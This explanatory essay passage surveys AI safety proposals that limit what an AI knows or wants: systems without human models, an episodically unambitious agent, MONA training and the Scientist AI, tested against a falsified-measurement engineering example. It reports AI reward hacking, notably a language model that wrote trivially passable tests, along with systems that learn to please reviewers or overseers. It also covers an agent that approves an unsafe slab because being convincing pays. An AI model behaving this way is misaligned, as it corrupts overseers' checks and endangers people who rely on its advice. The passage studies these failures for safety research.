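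Arbital outlines two ways to build such an AI. In the first, the AI is allowed to rewrite itself, but it detects when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and switches to an approved model. In the second, people choose every algorithm and give the AI little capacity to model humans.

The first design needs a reliable test for whether the AI is modelling a person, which is hard to build because people influence so much else. A forecast of electricity demand, for example, is partly a forecast of when people cook dinner. The second design needs constant supervision, and people could not keep up if the AI tried to open a new human-related subject every second. A commenter on the page doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness for safety, and argued that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something deeper is wrong with it.

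Kumar and Garrabrant, then at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They were mainly concerned with models of human judgments, such as which designs people would approve. What people approve can differ from what they would want after careful reflection.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. Reviewers test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. The reviewers' approval is better evidence that the designs are good if the AI has no model of the reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of its designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 20% of the bad designs, an approved design is good with probability 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.08), or 87%. If the AI has learned what reviewers like, they might approve 80% of the bad designs, and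 the probability falls to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.32), or 63%. This drop shows why Kumar and Garrabrant compare using human models to studying past tests instead of the subject.

Leaving out human models does not completely remove this problem. When developers rework the AI because reviewers rejected a visibly flawed design, the process still favours flaws that reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system.

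Knowledge of human values can also attract attackers. If an AI accurately represents what people value and tries to protect those things, others can influence it by threatening them. Such threats don't work on an AI without that knowledge.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that their proposal is hard to carry out. Defining a good transit system is difficult without modelling its passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Like Arbital's proposal, theirs is based on reasoning rather than experiment.

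### Leaving out goals beyond the task

Michael Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, restricted an agent's goal instead of its knowledge. Their theoretical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. At step *j* of an episode with *m* steps, numbered from 0, the agent tries to maximise

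V = E[r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_(m−1)]

where *E* is the expected value and each *r* is the reward at one step. The sum contains no reward from later episodes. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward that counts.

This argument works only if the agent learns correctly where its reward comes from. Its experience may fit two explanations equally well: the reward is the number the operator types, or the number the computer stores. Under the second, later events outside the room could still matter to the agent. To make the agent less likely to adopt such explanations, Cohen and colleagues give each model of the world an initial weight proportional to *β^ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the memory it uses during an episode and *β* lies between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.5, ten extra units of memory divide the weight by 1,024. A model that tracks how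 the outside world responds during an episode should need extra memory, so it should start with a lower weight.

Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that harmful models need more memory than harmless ones, and it gives no guarantee before the agent settles on harmless models. They call the agent "wildly intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a restatement, still describes the agent as impractical.

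Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical method called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. MONA does not prevent a model from earning undeserved reward in a single step, for example by flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for today's systems, because it may keep them from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

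### Ignorance and indifference

A system is ignorant of a fact if it does not represent that fact, and indifferent to an outcome if its goal does not favour that outcome over another. A translator may understand every clause of a contract and be indifferent to whether anyone signs it. KataGo, by contrast, is ignorant of who its opponent is.

Cohen and colleagues designed their agent to be indifferent to the outside world, rather than ignorant of it like the behaviorist genie. They note that a sufficiently advanced version would infer that an outside world exists without observing it, but they think it would remain safe even if it knew everything, because that knowledge would give it no reason to act there. Farquhar and colleagues similarly write that an agent may "know" how to gain undeserved reward over several steps but does not "care" about the later rewards.

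The Scientist AI takes the separation furthest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the version that their organisation, LawZero, is now building. It is meant to understand the world, including how people behave, without preferring any outcome. One part generates hypotheses and another estimates how probable they are. To keep the estimator neutral, its training must never depend on the consequences of its predictions. This is difficult when a prediction can change what it predicts, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that part of their solution is still unsolved.

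### An engineering adviser with falsified measurements

The obvious objection to deliberate ignorance is that a system that cannot represent a deceiver cannot account for the possibility that someone is deceiving it, so its advice is only as sound as the information people give it. This objection applies the third step of the argument from narrowness, the lack of an independent check, to a system that its designers made narrow on purpose.

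Suppose an AI advises engineers on whether a concrete slab can carry a building. The slab needs a strength of 30 megapascals (MPa) but has only 24. The contractor, who would have to pay for a new slab, submits twelve invented measurements that average 34 MPa with a standard deviation of 3.

An adviser that allows only for random measurement error correctly calculates a standard error of 3/√12, or about 0.87 MPa, which puts the average 4.6 standard errors above the requirement. It therefore concludes that the slab is safe. If the contractor invented 48 measurements with the same average and spread, the margin would rise to 9.2 standard errors, and the adviser would be even more confident.

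An adviser that allows for dishonesty also has to consider how often a weak slab comes with good results. Suppose 10% of slabs are weak, every sound slab gets good results, and a share *f* of contractors with weak slabs invent good ones. If weak slabs never get good results honestly, then

P(weak | good results) = 0.1f / (0.1f + 0.9)

If *f* is 20%, the probability that the slab is weak is 2.2%. If contractors close to bankruptcy cheat 60% of the time and this one is close to bankruptcy, the probability rises to 6.3%. Either risk could justify drilling a sample from the slab and having another laboratory test it. Taking more measurements from the same contractor would not reduce the risk, because a contractor who could invent 12 measurements could also invent 48.

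An adviser without models of people cannot work out that a contractor near bankruptcy has a stronger motive to cheat. It can still allow for bad data, but how well it does so depends on what its designers assume about errors. If they assume that each measurement has an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the adviser will put the chance that all twelve are wrong at about 2 in 10 quadrillion. If they also allow for a single fault that spoils every measurement from one source, such as a badly calibrated instrument, the adviser has a reason to ask for a second source. The objection is therefore too strong, because a system can doubt a set of measurements without any idea that someone might lie.

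A similar distinction appears in research on people. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes epistemic vigilance as the ability to monitor other people's reliability and motivations. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) separates vigilance about what a source knows from vigilance about its motives. An adviser without human models could track how accurate each contractor had been, but that record would not help if a contractor who had always been honest now had a reason to lie.

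The slab example is invented, and Go doesn't test it directly. KataGo had accurate information about the board but misjudged the positions, while this adviser reasons correctly from false measurements.

### Noticing that something is wrong

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing the objection. It simulates a bargaining game between agents that differ in how deeply they can model one another. In each of 12 rounds, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

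The receiver considers only simple senders, which either make random offers or try to keep as much as they can in the current round. It cannot represent a sender that plans around the receiver's beliefs. Such a sender opens with a generous offer, which a sender concerned only with the current round would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and that rejecting them would achieve nothing. The sender can then offer very little and keep 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

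A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so no single low offer contradicts the receiver's conclusion, but a long run of them is still suspicious. With eleven possible offers from 0 to 1, a random sender would make eleven offers in a row of 0.2 or less only about once in 1.6 million attempts.

Alon and colleagues added a check that compares the opponent's behaviour with what the agent's model predicts. If the two do not match, the agent stops relying on that model and plays defensively, for example by refusing to continue. They report that this made results fairer and reduced exploitation in both the bargaining game and a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can lose because it cannot represent a deceiver, and it shows that such an agent may detect that something is wrong without identifying what.

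These agents chose among a few explicit hypotheses, so the results may not carry over to a neural network trained on engineering data. A more sophisticated opponent can also take the check into account, though with less freedom to exploit the agent, and a check that is too sensitive flags honest behaviour as deception. In the slab example, the adviser might notice if the reported strength did not fit the concrete's density or age, but there would be no mismatch to notice if the invented figures were consistent with the rest of the file.

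### What an indifferent adviser would do

Cohen and colleagues' agent could in principle work out that the contractor had a reason to lie, but it might gain nothing by saying so. Its rewards end with the episode, while the slab may not crack for years. If the operator trusts the measurements and wants a clear answer, approving the slab could earn the agent more reward than raising doubts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has an incentive to be convincing, but an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell.

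One suggestion is to ask, in a new episode, for the best argument that a proposal will fail. An agent that understands the contractor's position could then earn its reward by questioning the measurements, while an agent without human models could use only physical evidence. MONA has a similar weakness, because if the overseer believes the false measurements, training rewards the adviser for believing them too.

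The Scientist AI's training method fits the example better. It attributes claims to their sources, so the adviser would learn the true claim that the contractor reported 34 MPa and treat the slab's actual strength as a separate question. It could then take the contractor's motives into account. This would work only if the attribution was correct. If the file wrongly named an independent laboratory as the source, the adviser would trust the figures too much. No experiment has tested the design on a case like this.

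### Suspicion supplied from outside

An engineer who knows about the contractor's finances could be suspicious where the adviser is not, and order an independent test. But the engineer might see only the conclusion that the slab is 4.6 standard errors above the requirement, and not notice that every measurement came from someone with a stake in the result. The engineer might also assume that the adviser had already checked the data, much as Go players tend to trust KataGo when it ignores a threat.

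The independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant recommend might not catch the problem, because the advice is correct for the slab that the measurements describe. The auditor would also have to check where the measurements came from, which is manageable for twelve results but not for thousands of sensor readings an hour.

A second program could do this work by modelling people and rating the reliability of each source. The adviser would stay ignorant, but the combined system would not, and Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns would apply to the second program. Those concerns might be less serious, since the program would only rate sources and not design anything. But it would also read material that the adviser never sees, such as the contractor's letters, which would give a dishonest contractor another way to mislead the system.

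Two programs can also share a weakness, as the copies of AlphaZero did in Connect Four. A checker trained on the same falsified records as the adviser might accept the same false figures.

Neither a person nor a program can settle the question by suspicion alone. Engineers can test a sample drilled from a slab, but they may have no second way to measure the pressure in a remote pipeline, and would then have to decide how much to rely on a source they cannot check.
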